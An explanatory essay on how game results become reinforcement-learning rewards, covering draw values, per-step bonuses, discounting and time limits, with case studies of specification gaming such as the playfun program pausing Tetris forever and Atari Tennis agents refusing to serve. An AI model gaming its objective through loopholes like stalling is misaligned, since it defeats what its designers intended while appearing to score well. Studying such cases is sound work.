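# What ties, resignations and partial credit in games show about specifying rewards

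## How a game's result becomes a reward

Chess, Go and football have rules that settle who has won. This makes games convenient for testing machine learning, because it is clear whether the program succeeded. Many of the strongest game-playing programs learned by reinforcement learning, a method in which a program acts, receives a number called a reward, and adjusts its behaviour to get larger rewards later. Whoever trains the program has to choose the rewards, because the rules of the game do not supply them. That means deciding how much a draw is worth compared with a win, whether to penalise each move, and how to treat a game that goes on too long.

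AlphaZero, a DeepMind program, learned chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and Go from little more than the rules. In *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) set the reward at −1 for a loss, 0 for a draw and +1 for a win. They stopped games that passed a maximum number of steps, recording a draw in chess and shogi and scoring the board position in Go. The laws of chess include neither the 0 for a draw nor that maximum, so the researchers had to choose both. An earlier program, AlphaGo Zero, needed no value for a draw because its designers assumed that every game of Go ends in a win or a loss.

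### Reward, policy and specification

The *reward* is the number that a training or search procedure tries to maximize, summed over a game. In AlphaZero's chess it is zero until the last move, and then −1, 0 or +1 for a loss, draw or win. A *policy* is the rule by which an agent, the program that acts, chooses its moves. "Always take the most valuable piece on offer" is a crude policy; in modern programs the policy is usually a neural network that turns a position into a probability for each legal move. An *episode* is one complete game, whether it ends by checkmate or by reaching a limit. In *self-play* the agent trains against copies or earlier versions of itself, as AlphaZero did for 44 million games of chess.

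The *specification* is everything that determines the agent's reward: the numbers, the rules for ending a game, the time limits and the scoring procedure. AlphaZero's maximum game length is as much a part of its specification as the +1. Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020), in *Specification gaming*, use the word in a similarly broad sense, and they define *specification gaming* as behaviour that satisfies the stated objective without achieving the outcome its designer intended. In one of their examples, researchers wanted a robot arm to stack a red Lego block on a blue one and rewarded it for the height of the red block's bottom face, but the arm flipped the red block over instead of stacking it.

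Krakovna and colleagues blame such behaviour on the specification, since the learning algorithm worked as intended. They also concede that no objective test separates a loophole from a good idea. They place move 37 of AlphaGo's second game against the Go champion Lee Sedol, which surprised experts and proved pivotal, at the opposite end of the same spectrum from the flipped block.

### What a draw is worth

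Write W, D and L for the rewards for a win, a draw and a loss, with W greater than L. Suppose that the agent receives nothing else, that nothing shrinks a reward for coming late, and that every game ends in one of the three results. A policy that wins with probability w, draws with probability d and loses with probability l earns on average

wW + dD + lL.

The probabilities add up to 1. Substituting 1 − w − d for l and rearranging gives

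L + (W − L)(w + δd), where δ = (D − L)/(W − L).

L and W − L are the same for every policy, and W − L is positive, so the best policy is the one with the highest w + δd. Here δ is the *draw value*, the reward for a draw on a scale where a loss counts 0 and a win counts 1.

In a game without draws, d is zero and δ drops out. Rewards of 1 and 0, +1 and −1, or 1000 and 999 for a win and a loss all rank policies in the same order, though the size of the numbers may still affect how smoothly an algorithm learns. A trainer therefore has a choice to make about the goal only when there is a third outcome, and the only choice is the value of δ.

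The value of a draw matters when a player has to choose between safety and risk. Suppose the player can take a guaranteed draw or choose a line of play that wins with probability p and otherwise loses. After rescaling, the draw is worth δ and the gamble is worth p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0 = p, so the player should gamble when p is greater than δ.

| Scoring | W, D, L | Draw value δ | Gamble if the chance of winning exceeds | Choice at p = 0.4 |
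|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 1, ½, 0 | ½ | 50% | Draw |
| AlphaZero | +1, 0, −1 | ½ | 50% | Draw |
| Football league | 3, 1, 0 | ⅓ | 33.3% | Gamble |
| Must-win game | 1, 0, 0 | 0 | 0% | Gamble |

If the chance of winning is p = 0.4, the football team expects 1.2 points from the gamble and 1 from the draw, while the chess player expects 0.4 from the gamble and 0.5 from the draw. Suppose the gamble can also end in a draw, with probabilities w, d and l of winning, drawing and losing, and let δ be the value of a draw as a fraction of a win. The gamble is then worth w + δd and the certain draw is worth δ, so the gamble has the higher expected score when w/(w + l), the share of wins among games that aren't drawn, is greater than δ.

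In the bottom row, where δ = 0, a player who can no longer win has no reason to prefer a draw to a loss. *On Monte-Carlo tree search for deterministic games with alternate moves* (2017) raises this problem for search programs that count draws as losses for simplicity. Such a program looks for a winning move and gives up once it finds no prospect of one.

The trainer can't avoid choosing a value for a draw by giving the program only a ranking, with a win above a draw and a draw above a loss. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) gives a small example in which an agent can take a safe option worth 0, or a gamble that pays either r or −10 with equal chances. The ranking of the results is the same for every positive r, but the gamble is better on average at r = 11 and the safe option is better at r = 9. In the terms used above, the safe option is at 10/21 in the first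 case, below the ½ chance of winning the gamble, and at 10/19 in the second, above it. Chess players all agree on how to rank the three results, but that ranking is compatible with any δ between 0 and 1.

### Why self-play favours a draw worth half a win

If both players get their rewards from the same table, the rewards add up to W + L when one of them wins and 2D when they draw. These totals are equal only if D is the average of W and L, which means that δ = ½. A game that meets this condition is *constant-sum*, and *zero-sum* if the total is 0. Chess is constant-sum because the players' scores always add up to one point, but football isn't, since the total is three points after a win and two after a draw.

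The condition applies when both players have the *same* table. The total is also constant if a draw is worth δ to one player and 1 − δ to the other. For example, the game is constant-sum if one player must win and a draw is as good as a win for the opponent.

Self-play methods rely on the two players' values summing to 1. In *Beyond Search-Imitation*, Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski (2026) train a chess network to estimate a position's value for the side to move, defined as the probability of a win plus half the probability of a draw. After a move, the network's estimate v is the opponent's value, so they use 1 − v for the player who moved, and justify this by the zero-sum symmetry of self-play. The subtraction would give the wrong value if a draw were worth ⅓ of a win, as in football. A certain draw would give the opponent v = ⅓ and the mover 1 − v = ⅔, twice the correct value. In general, if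 a draw is worth δ, the subtraction overstates the mover's value by (1 − 2δ) times the probability of a draw, an error that disappears only at δ = ½.

A programmer can fix that error by keeping separate estimates for a win, a draw and a loss and calculating each side's value from them. The lost theoretical guarantees are harder to recover. According to *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a survey of the field, one policy can play both sides of a symmetric zero-sum game if the position is reversed for the second player, which allows ordinary single-agent training. In such games, if nothing is hidden from either player, self-play provably converges to a Nash equilibrium, a pair of policies from which neither player can gain by changing policy alone. When the players' interests are not exactly opposed, self-play can cycle through policies and end with one that opponents easily exploit.

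In *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, Garrido-Merchán (2026) finds that when rewards sum to a constant, the case for self-play with search and a learned value function rests on experimental success. The theory covers only the limit in which the program can store a separate value for every position. When the rewards do not sum to a constant, he finds that no training procedure converges to a Nash equilibrium in general, so the trainer has to choose another target, such as the best reply to a given population of opponents.

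A trainer can still use a draw value of ⅓ in self-play, but lowering δ to discourage draws changes the kind of game as well as the agent's attitude to risk. Most trainers keep the draw value midway between a win and a loss. *GameSmith* (2026), a system for self-play on hundreds of synthesised games, gives both players 0 after a draw. Some chess engines have a setting that moves the draw value away from the middle.

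### Rewards that arrive at every step

The reward could be rescaled freely only because it was given solely for the final result. Adding a constant c at every step raises the total for a game of T steps by cT. Because games differ in length, this can change which outcomes earn more, even though the reward for winning stays the same. For example, suppose a win is worth 1 and a loss 0. With a bonus of 0.01 per move, a loss after 200 moves earns 2.0, more than the 1.3 for a win after 30 moves. With a penalty of 0.01 per move, a win after 200 moves earns −1.0, less than the −0.3 for a loss after 30 moves.

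*Models of human preference for learning reward functions* gives a clear example. An agent in a grid loses 1 point for each step until it reaches a goal, so it takes the shortest route. If it gained 1 point per step instead, its best policy would be never to reach the goal. If every episode had the same length, the change would add the same amount to every policy's total, so the best policy would stay the same.

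The sign of the reward matters because an episode earns nothing after it ends, and zero is better than a stream of penalties but worse than a stream of bonuses. *DERAIL* (2020), a set of diagnostic tasks for learning algorithms, includes a pair of tasks based on this. In both, the agent can move back and forth between two states until time runs out, or enter a third state that ends the episode. It should keep moving if every step earns +1 and end the episode at once if every step earns −1.

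Such a constant can enter a reward without anyone choosing it. In adversarial imitation learning, a program learns its reward from an expert's behaviour by training a second network to distinguish the expert's actions from the agent's. One common formula for turning that network's output into a reward is always positive, and another is always negative. *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (2018) attributes part of the reported success of these formulas to the match between sign and task. The positive formula suits environments where the goal is to stay alive, while the negative one suits tasks with a cost per step but cannot express a bonus for survival. *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020) describes a mismatch in which an agent with positive rewards loops to keep collecting them and never completes its task. A good score when the sign suits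 the task may therefore be weak evidence that the program learned what the expert was doing.

### Discounting

Many reinforcement learning methods also discount later rewards, multiplying each one by a factor γ, a number below 1, for every step of delay. Discounting keeps the total finite in tasks that never end and gives an agent a reason to finish sooner. Without it, an agent in a maze where escape earns 1 and everything else earns 0 would get the same total no matter how long it took to escape.

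Discounting also breaks the rescaling result, even when only the last move carries a reward. Let γ be 0.99 and compare a draw now with a certain win 69 steps later. If a win, draw and loss are worth 1, ½ and 0, the draw is worth 0.5 and the win 0.99^69, or about 0.4998, so the agent should take the draw. If they are worth +1, 0 and −1, the draw is worth 0 and the win still about 0.4998, so the agent should play on, even though both tables put a draw halfway between a loss and a win. The second table also gives a losing agent a reason to hold out, because a later −1 is discounted more, while under the first a loss is worth 0 whenever it comes.

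The same weakness appears when a game never ends. The player receives no final reward, so the total is 0. If a win, draw and loss score 1, ½ and 0, that total equals a loss, but if they score +1, 0 and −1, it equals a draw. Under the second scheme, a losing player gains by keeping the game going forever, if the rules and the software allow it. *Stalling* is the general term for prolonging or freezing a game because doing so earns at least as much reward as playing on. The best-known case is a Nintendo-playing program that paused Tetris.

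### Games that end and games that are cut off

Trainers usually prevent endless games by capping the number of steps. Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues (2017), in *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish two purposes for such a time limit. It may be part of the task, as it is in football. Or the trainer may want a policy that works indefinitely, and may interrupt episodes only to give the agent more varied experience.

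If the time limit is part of the task, the agent needs to know how much time remains. Pardo and colleagues illustrate this with a game of two states. In the first, the agent can stay and receive nothing, or jump to the second and receive a reward of 1. Once there, it loses 1 at every step and cannot leave. The best policy is to wait and jump at the last step. An agent that doesn't know how much time remains cannot learn this policy, and does best by never jumping.

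A time limit also changes how much risk is worth taking. In another of their tasks, a car sits in a slow queue, nine places from an exit, and earns a reward only if it gets there. Staying in the queue advances the car half the time. Overtaking advances it 80% of the time and causes a crash 10% of the time. When there is plenty of time left, staying in the queue is safer. But a car still in the queue when time runs out earns no more than a crashed one, so near the limit overtaking is worth the risk, as attacking is for a team that must win.

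If a time limit exists only for convenience in training, treating it as a real ending teaches the agent the wrong behavior. Pardo and colleagues trained a simulated one-legged robot to hop forward, with a limit of 300 time steps, and told it how much time remained. It learned to throw itself forward just before the limit and fall, which is the right strategy if the task really ends there but useless if the robot has to keep hopping.

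Their remedy for the second purpose changes one line of the calculation. These learning algorithms estimate a position's value by adding the reward just received to the estimated value of what follows. At a true ending nothing follows, so the second term is 0. When an episode is cut off, the algorithm should instead use its estimate of the value of what would have followed. With that change, a hopping robot trained on episodes of 200 steps kept going for at least a million.

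The standard software once made this mistake easy to make. The Farama Foundation's *Handling Time Limits* explains that versions of the OpenAI Gym library before 0.26 used a single "done" signal for both cases. Its successor, Gymnasium, separates *termination*, when the episode reaches an end defined by the task, from *truncation*, when something outside the task stops it. *Gymnasium Terminated Truncated Step API*, also from the foundation, sets out the convention that only a terminal state automatically has value 0.

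The distinction between an ending under the rules and a cut-off also applies to board games. A draw by repetition ends a chess game under the rules. AlphaZero's maximum game length was a cut-off, and Silver and colleagues scored games that reached it as draws. This added another way to draw during training, so a side in a lost position could receive 0 instead of −1 by surviving to the limit. The practical effect depends on how often games reached the limit.

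### All wins count the same

When the reward depends only on the result and is not discounted, every win earns W, whether it takes 20 moves or 200, and whether a Go player wins by half a point or by fifty. *Score vs. Winrate in Score-Based Games* (2022) notes that the Go programs descended from AlphaGo, which receive 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, maximise the chance of winning regardless of the margin.

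Whether this indifference between wins is a fault depends on what the trainer wanted. If the aim is to win, the indifference is right, and a program that gives up thirty points to make a half-point win safer has chosen well. Schmidt, Moran and colleagues (2020), in *Self-Play Learning Without a Reward Metric*, argue that it can still lose games, because slack moves can give away an advantage. They tested a simple game in which two chess kings try to reach opposite ends of a small board, with a draw declared if play runs too long. In one position, one move wins in 11 turns and another in 15, but a reward based only on the result is the same for both. Agents trained on that reward took time to unlearn moves that let the game run to a draw against a perfect player. Those moves turned wins into draws, which earn less even under that reward. A perfect learner would have avoided them, so the fault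 lies at least partly in the learning.

The obvious fix is to give larger rewards for better wins, for instance 1 plus a small multiple of the margin. The trainer must then decide how much extra risk of losing to accept for one more point of margin. This is the same problem as choosing the value of a draw, but with many more outcomes. Schmidt and colleagues try to avoid the decision by using only a ranking of outcomes. Their program rewards each game by the share of recent training games that turned out worse.

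But ranking the results doesn't determine which gambles are worth taking, so Schmidt and colleagues use the training games to set the value of a draw. In the plain version of their formula, a player that has recently won twice as often as it has lost receives −⅓ for a draw, on a scale from −1 to +1. That is a third of the way from a loss to a win, as in football. The player's opponent receives +⅓, which keeps the game zero-sum, and both figures change with the record of recent games. For cases where the spacing of the rewards matters, Schmidt and colleagues offer an adjustable bonus for outright wins, which they note is another number for the trainer to set.

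## The Nintendo program that paused Tetris

In 2013 the programmer Tom Murphy wrote two programs to play games for the Nintendo Entertainment System, a home console of the 1980s. The first, learnfun, takes a short recording of a person playing and works out what counts as progress. The second, playfun, searches for button presses that produce more of it. In Tetris, a puzzle in which the player packs falling pieces into complete rows, playfun stacked the pieces badly, paused the game just before losing, and left it paused. Murphy presented the work in *The First Level of Super Mario Bros. is Easy with Lexicographic Orderings* (2013) at SIGBOVIK, a conference for mostly joke research, with a note that this paper was real.

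### How learnfun infers progress

The NES has 2,048 bytes of general-purpose memory, each holding a number from 0 to 255. Games usually keep facts such as the score or the number of lives in fixed places. Learnfun doesn't use the picture or the sound. It is based on the assumption that winning makes some of these numbers go up.

A single byte often can't capture progress. When the player in Super Mario Bros. advances from world 1, level 4 to world 2, level 1, the level number falls from 4 to 1. Learnfun therefore uses *lexicographic orderings*, which rank lists of bytes the way words are ordered in a dictionary. A later byte matters only if all the earlier ones are equal. With the world first and the level second, 2-1 ranks above 1-4.

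Learnfun builds each list one byte at a time. It looks at the pairs of consecutive frames in the recording (the NES draws about 60 frames a second) where every byte already on the list stays the same. It then randomly picks a byte that never falls within those pairs and rises in at least one, and adds it to the end of the list. It repeats this until no byte qualifies. Murphy runs this procedure many times, on the whole recording, on each tenth of it, and on frames spaced evenly through it. He varies the frames because Mario sometimes has to step back to get around an obstacle, and a list that had to hold at every frame would exclude his position.

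Learnfun then gives each ordering a weight. It ranks the distinct values that the ordering took during the recording, from 0 for the lowest to nearly 1 for the highest, and the weight is the rank at the last frame minus the rank at the first. A score that starts at zero and keeps rising gets a weight close to 1. So does a frame counter, a number that a game increases by one every frame to keep time, so the weights don't distinguish the two. Some of the orderings that learnfun found for Tetris rise perfectly smoothly through the whole recording, menus included, and Murphy takes these to be frame counters.

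### How playfun chooses its buttons

Playfun runs the game in an emulator, a program that imitates the console. The emulator can save and restore the complete state of a game, and the same button presses from the same state always give the same result. Playfun can therefore try a sequence of presses, check the result, and go back. It builds its sequences mostly from ten-frame chunks of the human player's button presses, using common chunks more often.

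Playfun keeps 40 candidate continuations, called futures, each between 50 and 800 frames long. Each round of the search chooses the next ten frames of the game. The first ten frames of each future serve as a possible next step. Playfun plays each step, then plays all the futures from the resulting position and uses the weighted orderings to compare the memory at the end with the memory at the start. It totals the results for each step, counting the futures in which the orderings rise, and adds the step with the best total to the game. It then replaces the worst futures with random ones or altered copies of the best. Each round tries about 1,600 continuations to choose a sixth of a second of play, and Murphy needed about an hour of computing for every 1,000 frames.

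Nothing in this procedure refers to losing. When Mario dies, the memory hardly changes at first, and the orderings fall only when he is sent back to a checkpoint. The search can't properly avoid death unless its futures are long enough to reach that moment. Even then, it may accept a death that lowers the orderings only slightly. After his first clean run through the second level, Mario immediately jumped into the first pit of the third. Murphy believes this was the best future available by the program's measure, since going back one screen was a small loss and the objective did not include the number of lives.

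### Tetris and Bubble Bobble

Murphy had tuned playfun on Super Mario Bros. and ran it on the other games with the same settings, reporting the first attempt at each. In Tetris, playfun moved in and out of the menus for several seconds before starting. Murphy judged that it then placed the pieces worse than random play would, and it completed no rows. Just before the next piece would have ended the game, it pressed Start, which paused the game, and did not press it again.

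He attributes the stacking to the few points earned for placing a piece, which probably looked like progress, so the search dropped pieces quickly instead of packing them. *Applying Artificial Intelligence to Nintendo Tetris*, a detailed analysis of the game's code, shows that a piece that completes no row earns points only if the player holds the Down button until it lands. The game also keeps a running count of the pieces that have appeared. Learnfun's test could accept that count as readily as the score, so dropping pieces may have looked like progress even when it earned no points.

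The pause has a different cause. Discussing another game, Murphy suggests that paused states probably look like modest progress because some bytes keep rising, such as the cursor that tracks the position in the music. Tetris has a frame counter that could have the same effect. According to *Applying Artificial Intelligence to Nintendo Tetris*, it increases every frame, whichever screen the player is on.

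Suppose, as a made-up example, that the orderings that follow the clock have a total weight of 1, and those that follow the score and the pieces have a total weight of 3. If play continues safely, everything rises and the future scores +4. If the game stays paused, only the clock rises and the future scores +1. If the game ends and a new one begins, the clock rises but the score goes back to zero, so the future scores 1 − 3 = −2. The program therefore keeps playing as long as its search finds safe continuations, and pauses when it finds none. Murphy did not trace which bytes would have fallen at the end of the Tetris game, so this is only a plausible reconstruction.

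In Bubble Bobble, a game about dinosaurs that trap monsters in bubbles, pausing turned out to be useful. On its last life and in a bad position, playfun paused for about a thousand frames, then resumed and quickly killed three monsters. A thousand frames is a hundred rounds of search. In each round, playfun used up part of its futures and tried new ones while the monsters stayed where they were. The pause gave it roughly another hour to search from the same position, until it found a good continuation.

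Murphy's comment on the pause was "the only winning move is not to play." Further searching could not have helped, because Tetris ends when there is no room for the next piece to appear, and by then no sequence of buttons could clear the space. The game's usual mode also has no final level to win. Hamilton (2024), in *After almost 40 years, someone finally beat 'Tetris'*, reports that the first person credited with beating the Nintendo version, a 13-year-old, did it by breaking the game.

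### A tie in The Karate Kid

Playfun also played The Karate Kid, which opens with a tournament of four fights. The human recording covered only the first two. Playfun reached the final and brought both fighters to zero health simultaneously. The game awards a tie to the computer's fighter, so the run ended back at the title screen. In the previous section's terms, the draw value is 0 for the player and 1 for the opponent.

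That rule did not affect how playfun fought. The main aim in a fight is to lower the opponent's health, but learnfun looks only for bytes that rise. The player's own health also falls during a fight, which may be why playfun did so little to avoid damage. Murphy proposes letting each byte in an ordering count either upwards or downwards. Learnfun might then overfit, because it could find an ordering to fit almost any short recording, whether or not that ordering had anything to do with winning.

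*Specification Gaming Examples*, a copy of a list of such cases, includes one from a video Murphy made in 2014 in which a draw did help playfun. When it was about to lose at ice hockey, playfun used a bug to make an opposing player disappear, and the game ended in a draw. The entry says playfun forced the draw, but the Karate Kid example is a reason not to assume that the objective included anything about draws.

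### Did the program learn not to lose?

The Tetris story is usually told in a simpler form. In Kotaku's version, Murphy used high scores to teach an AI to play, and it paused the game so that it would never lose. People often conclude that a machine told not to lose will find a way to avoid losing that nobody wanted.

Learnfun inferred playfun's objective from Murphy's recording, and the score was at most one part of it. Murphy did not choose the score as the goal or write a penalty for losing. Playfun found the pause by trying out continuations in the emulator and returning to a saved state. It adjusts how often it uses certain button sequences as it plays, but it did not learn to pause the way a reinforcement learning agent learns a policy. An agent without saved states would have had to lose real games first, but it could then have carried the habit into new ones, whereas playfun would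 have to search again.

A program tuned for survival plays the same version of Tetris well. *Applying Artificial Intelligence to Nintendo Tetris* describes this program, which considers every way of placing the current piece and the next, and rates the resulting stack by features such as its height and the number of holes. The author compared different weights for these features by counting how many pieces the program survived with each set. Several randomly chosen sets already did well, so the tuning explains little of the program's success. The program couldn't choose to pause because its search considered only placements, and pausing wouldn't have improved its result because a paused game adds no pieces to the count. A goal of not losing therefore leads to a frozen game only if the program can stop play and doing so doesn't lower its measured survival.

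The usual lesson still holds in a narrower form. Learnfun's orderings contained an unintended bonus for each passing frame, like the constant rewards per step discussed earlier. The search could pause the game as an ordinary action, and pausing stopped everything that could go wrong while the bonus kept accumulating. This is stalling in the strict sense, and it is fair to attribute it to the objective.

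Playfun's bad stacking is a weaker example of specification gaming than its pausing. *Specification gaming examples in AI*, a post introducing a collection of examples, reserves the term mainly for clear hacks and excludes solutions that are merely poor. Playfun may have stacked badly partly because its search didn't look far enough ahead, or try enough sequences of moves, to find that completing rows scores more points. A commenter in the forum thread *NES-game playing AI* argued that Playfun would still have paused if its search had looked far enough ahead to complete rows. That seems right for any lost position, though a program that stacked better would reach such positions later.

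### Removing the pause

Murphy disliked the obvious fix of simply blacklisting the Start button. He wanted a method that needed no knowledge of particular games, and both Tetris and Bubble Bobble require Start to get through the menus. Without Start during play, playfun would have stacked the Tetris pieces just as badly and lost the game instead of pausing it. It would also have gone without the extra searching time that helped it in Bubble Bobble.

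Banning the pause button also wouldn't remove the reward for waiting. While developing playfun, Murphy sometimes found that all its futures had become sequences with no button presses, because the frame counters and the music cursor kept rising anyway. He had to limit how common any one chunk of button presses could become and keep some futures completely random. Waiting is dangerous in Tetris because the pieces keep falling, but in some other games a player can stall without a pause button, for instance by not serving in Atari Tennis.

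Murphy suggested letting playfun skip a turn, adding no inputs to the game while it replaces its futures and searches again. This would give playfun the extra search time it gained by pausing in Bubble Bobble, without advancing the game. In the lost Tetris position, though, playfun could freeze the game without pausing it, by skipping turns forever. A limit on skipping would eventually force it to act, and the objective would again favour a pause. The objective might even favour a pause from the start, because the frame counter rises during a pause but not during a skipped turn.

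Another possibility is to correct the objective. In *Bot that plays NES games by making numbers go higher*, a forum discussion of the program, Patashu suggested giving less and less weight to values that rise whatever the player does. But Patashu also noted that some of these values may stop rising while a character is dying, which makes them useful warnings, and that a recording with few deaths would not reveal this. Even a perfect filter might not be enough for Tetris. With the clock removed from the made-up example, the pause is worth 0 and losing is worth −3, so pausing still scores higher than losing.

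## Atari Tennis and the player who will not serve

In Tennis for the Atari 2600, a home console released in 1977, a player can stall without a pause button by not serving. The reward is +1 for each rally won and −1 for each rally lost. When it is the player's turn to serve, the game waits indefinitely for them to press the joystick's fire button. A player who never serves therefore scores 0, while one who loses every rally of a set (six games of four rallies each) scores −24.

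Researchers noticed the problem when they first used the console as a general test for learning programs. *The Arcade Learning Environment* (Bellemare, Naddaf and colleagues, 2012) presents software that runs Atari games in an emulator, passes on the agent's joystick movements and usually reports the change in score as the reward. The software can also end an episode after a set number of frames, because a few games might otherwise never finish. The paper's example is an agent that prolongs a game of Tennis forever by never serving.

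### When waiting pays

If the server loses a rally with probability q, serving is worth (1 − q) − q = 1 − 2q on average and waiting is worth 0, so waiting is better whenever q is greater than ½. A beginner who loses 90% of rallies averages −0.8 per serve. The player faces the same choice as in the earlier example, between a gamble and a certain draw worth halfway between a win and a loss.

Many people would score higher in Tennis if they never served. *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?* (Toromanoff, Wirbel and Moutarde, 2019) lists the scores of the human beginner with whom researchers usually compare their agents. In Tennis, the beginner scored −8.3 and random play scored −23.92. The usual scale puts random play at 0% and the beginner at 100%, so an agent that never serves, and therefore scores 0, gets 23.92/15.62, or 153%. In Double Dunk, a basketball game, the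 beginner scored −16.4 and random play scored −18.14, so a score of 0 comes to more than 1,000%. Someone who saw only the percentages might think the agent had mastered both games.

A player who is winning can also have a reason to stop. The serve changes hands after each game, and nobody can refuse to receive. A player might win most rallies when serving but none when the computer serves. Winning the first three rallies of a service game puts this player 3 points up. Winning the fourth adds 1 but hands the serve to the computer, which wins the next four. The player is then back at 0 and can gain at most 3 from the next service game before facing the same choice. The best policy is therefore to stop serving at 40–0 and keep the 3 points.

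### What the learners did

Bellemare and colleagues trained agents with SARSA(λ), a reinforcement learning method that estimates how much reward will follow each action. They tried five ways of describing the game to the agent, four based on the screen and one on the console's memory. Each agent trained for 5,000 episodes of at most five minutes, then played 500 more for its score. The researchers repeated this 30 times. In Tennis, agents given the Basic description averaged −0.2, and agents given each of the other four (BASS, DISCO, LSH and RAM) averaged −0.1.

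None of them beat a policy that did nothing, which scored 0. The same was true in Double Dunk and in Journey Escape, where the player guides a rock band past people who take its money. Bellemare and colleagues write that the no-action policy did best in these games "by essentially refusing to play". They point out that an agent needs fairly elaborate behaviour to win a point in Tennis but only simple behaviour to avoid losing one.

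An agent that stops serving gets no practice at rallies, so it remains likely to lose them and waiting continues to look like the best choice. A better policy was available, though. The researchers also tested UCT, a search method that tries out actions in the emulator before choosing one, much as playfun did. Looking up to five seconds ahead, it averaged +2.8 in Tennis with the same reward. Winning therefore scored higher than stalling, and the learners settled for 0 because they never became good enough to win.

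A simpler search, which tried every sequence of actions but looked only about a third of a second ahead, averaged −23.8. A rally usually takes longer than that to lose, so the search probably didn't look far enough ahead to link the serve to the lost point, as it would need to do to find the loophole of doing nothing.

Some learning agents missed it too. *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (Machado, Bellemare and colleagues, 2017) compared two algorithms under the same conditions. Games lasted at most five minutes. At each step there was a 25% chance that the emulator would repeat the previous action instead of the new one, which prevented agents from succeeding by memorising a sequence. One algorithm was SARSA(λ) with a set of hand-designed features called Blob-PROST. The other was DQN, which trains a neural network to estimate the value of each action from the screen.

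After 200 million frames, or about 38 days of play, SARSA(λ) averaged −0.1 in Tennis and DQN averaged −23.9. Neither score had changed by more than 0.1 since the first 10 million frames. DQN was doing no better than random play and could have gained almost 24 points by doing nothing. Both algorithms had the same reward, time limit and discount factor, so the difference must come from how they learned. Machado and colleagues do not isolate the cause. They describe both algorithms as making little progress in Tennis, which is a fair judgement of how well they played, but the two scores are almost as far apart as the scores for stalling and for total defeat.

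Toromanoff and colleagues tested two successors of DQN on Tennis. Rainbow, which adds six improvements to DQN, scored 0, and their own extension, Rainbow-IQN, scored −0.03. An agent can score 0 without having learned to avoid playing, because agents in many Atari games, as they note, get stuck by not pressing the button that starts play. But Rainbow-IQN scored −3.19 after 10 million frames and −0.02 after 50 million, which suggests that it had been playing and losing, then mostly stopped playing. Toromanoff and colleagues trained each algorithm only once on this game.

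The table compares these results with those from the other two games. The studies measured scores in different ways, so small differences between their results mean little.

| Agent | Study | Tennis | Double Dunk | Journey Escape |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No action | Bellemare and colleagues | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Random actions | Bellemare and colleagues | −24.0 | −15.6 | −18,202 |
| SARSA(λ), five versions | Bellemare and colleagues | −0.2 to −0.1 | −23.2 to −13.1 | −14,731 to −8,441 |
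| UCT search | Bellemare and colleagues | +2.8 | +24.0 | +7,683 |
| SARSA(λ) with Blob-PROST | Machado and colleagues | −0.1 | −6.9 | −4,589 (at 100 million frames) |
| DQN | Machado and colleagues | −23.9 | −8.7 | −3,503 |
| Rainbow | Toromanoff and colleagues | 0 | 0 | −645 |
| Rainbow-IQN | Toromanoff and colleagues | −0.03 | +1.3 | −736 |

No learning agent in the table reached 0 in Journey Escape, although doing nothing would have been enough to do so. DQN's score fell with training, from −2,220 after 10 million frames to −3,503 after 200 million. In Double Dunk, four of the five original SARSA(λ) agents scored below random play.

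One of Bellemare and colleagues' baselines may explain why their agents stalled in Tennis but not in the other two games. It repeats whichever single action scores best, but acts at random 5% of the time. At 12 decisions a second, a five-minute game includes about 180 random actions, and half of the console's 18 actions press the fire button. The baseline still scored −0.3 in Tennis, probably because its repeated action kept the player where pressing fire could not start a rally. The same kind of policy scored −20.3 in Double Dunk and −10,694 in Journey Escape.

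The SARSA(λ) agents also acted at random 5% of the time to keep discovering new possibilities. In Tennis, an agent could stall despite these random actions. In the other two games, random actions would have kept restarting play, so an agent would rarely have experienced a long stall and had little chance to learn that stalling was worthwhile. This explanation must be incomplete, because DQN acted at random only 1% of the time after its early training and still lost nearly every rally in Tennis.

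### Ending the game without changing the score

A cap on frames ends a stalled game but leaves its score at 0, so a player who loses most rallies still does better by waiting. Bellemare and colleagues added the cap to make sure every game would end, and it implies no judgement about whether an agent should serve. The correction that Pardo and colleagues recommend for interrupted episodes wouldn't help either, because the estimated value of stalling for longer is also 0.

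The cap distorts results even in games where stalling isn't an issue. In Atlantis, a shooting game in which good agents never lose, the score depends mostly on the time allowed. Rainbow scored 129,392 in five minutes and 858,765 in thirty. Toromanoff and colleagues wanted to compare agents with human world records, which players had set over several hours, so they raised the cap to 100 hours and instead ended a game when the agent went five minutes without any reward. This *stuck-time limit* also dealt with emulator bugs that could freeze Battle Zone and Yar's Revenge forever.

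The new limit is based on the assumption that nothing worthwhile is happening if five minutes pass without a reward. That is reasonable in Tennis, but less so in a game such as Montezuma's Revenge, where an agent may need thousands of actions to earn its first points. Any reward resets the timer, so the limit does not stop an agent that repeatedly collects the same small bonus.

In Tennis, Rainbow scored 0 and Rainbow-IQN scored −0.03 whether the limit was a five-minute cap, a thirty-minute cap or the stuck-time limit. Toromanoff and colleagues had argued that agents learn to do nothing in this game even with a cap, so the cap harms the evaluation of other games for no benefit. Their summary figures exclude Tennis and Double Dunk because neither game has a registered world record.

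### Making the server pay for waiting

To change the agent's behavior, the trainer has to change the reward for waiting. PettingZoo, a software library for training several agents together, includes a two-player version of the game. According to the documentation page *Tennis*, a player who does not serve within three seconds of receiving the ball loses 1 point, and the timer restarts. The page's version history lists "No action timer" as a change in an earlier release, so the current software may no longer enforce this rule.

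Under the rule as described, waiting three seconds loses 1 point and serving is worth 1 − 2q, which is greater than −1 unless the server is certain to lose. Even then, the server should not wait, because losing every rally from 0–0 ends the set with a loss of at most 24 points, while waiting five minutes loses 100. A player ahead at 40–0 also no longer has a reason to stop there. Waiting slightly less than three seconds still carries no penalty, but it no longer lets anyone avoid the rally.

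The penalty means the game is no longer purely zero-sum, as PettingZoo acknowledges. It takes 1 from the server and gives the receiver nothing, so the two rewards add up to −1 instead of 0, and self-play loses some of the guarantees described earlier. If both agents learn to serve on time, the penalty never applies and their rewards still add up to zero, so the problem is confined to training, while agents are still slow to serve. Giving the receiver a point whenever the timer runs out would restore the zero total without changing the server's incentive to serve.

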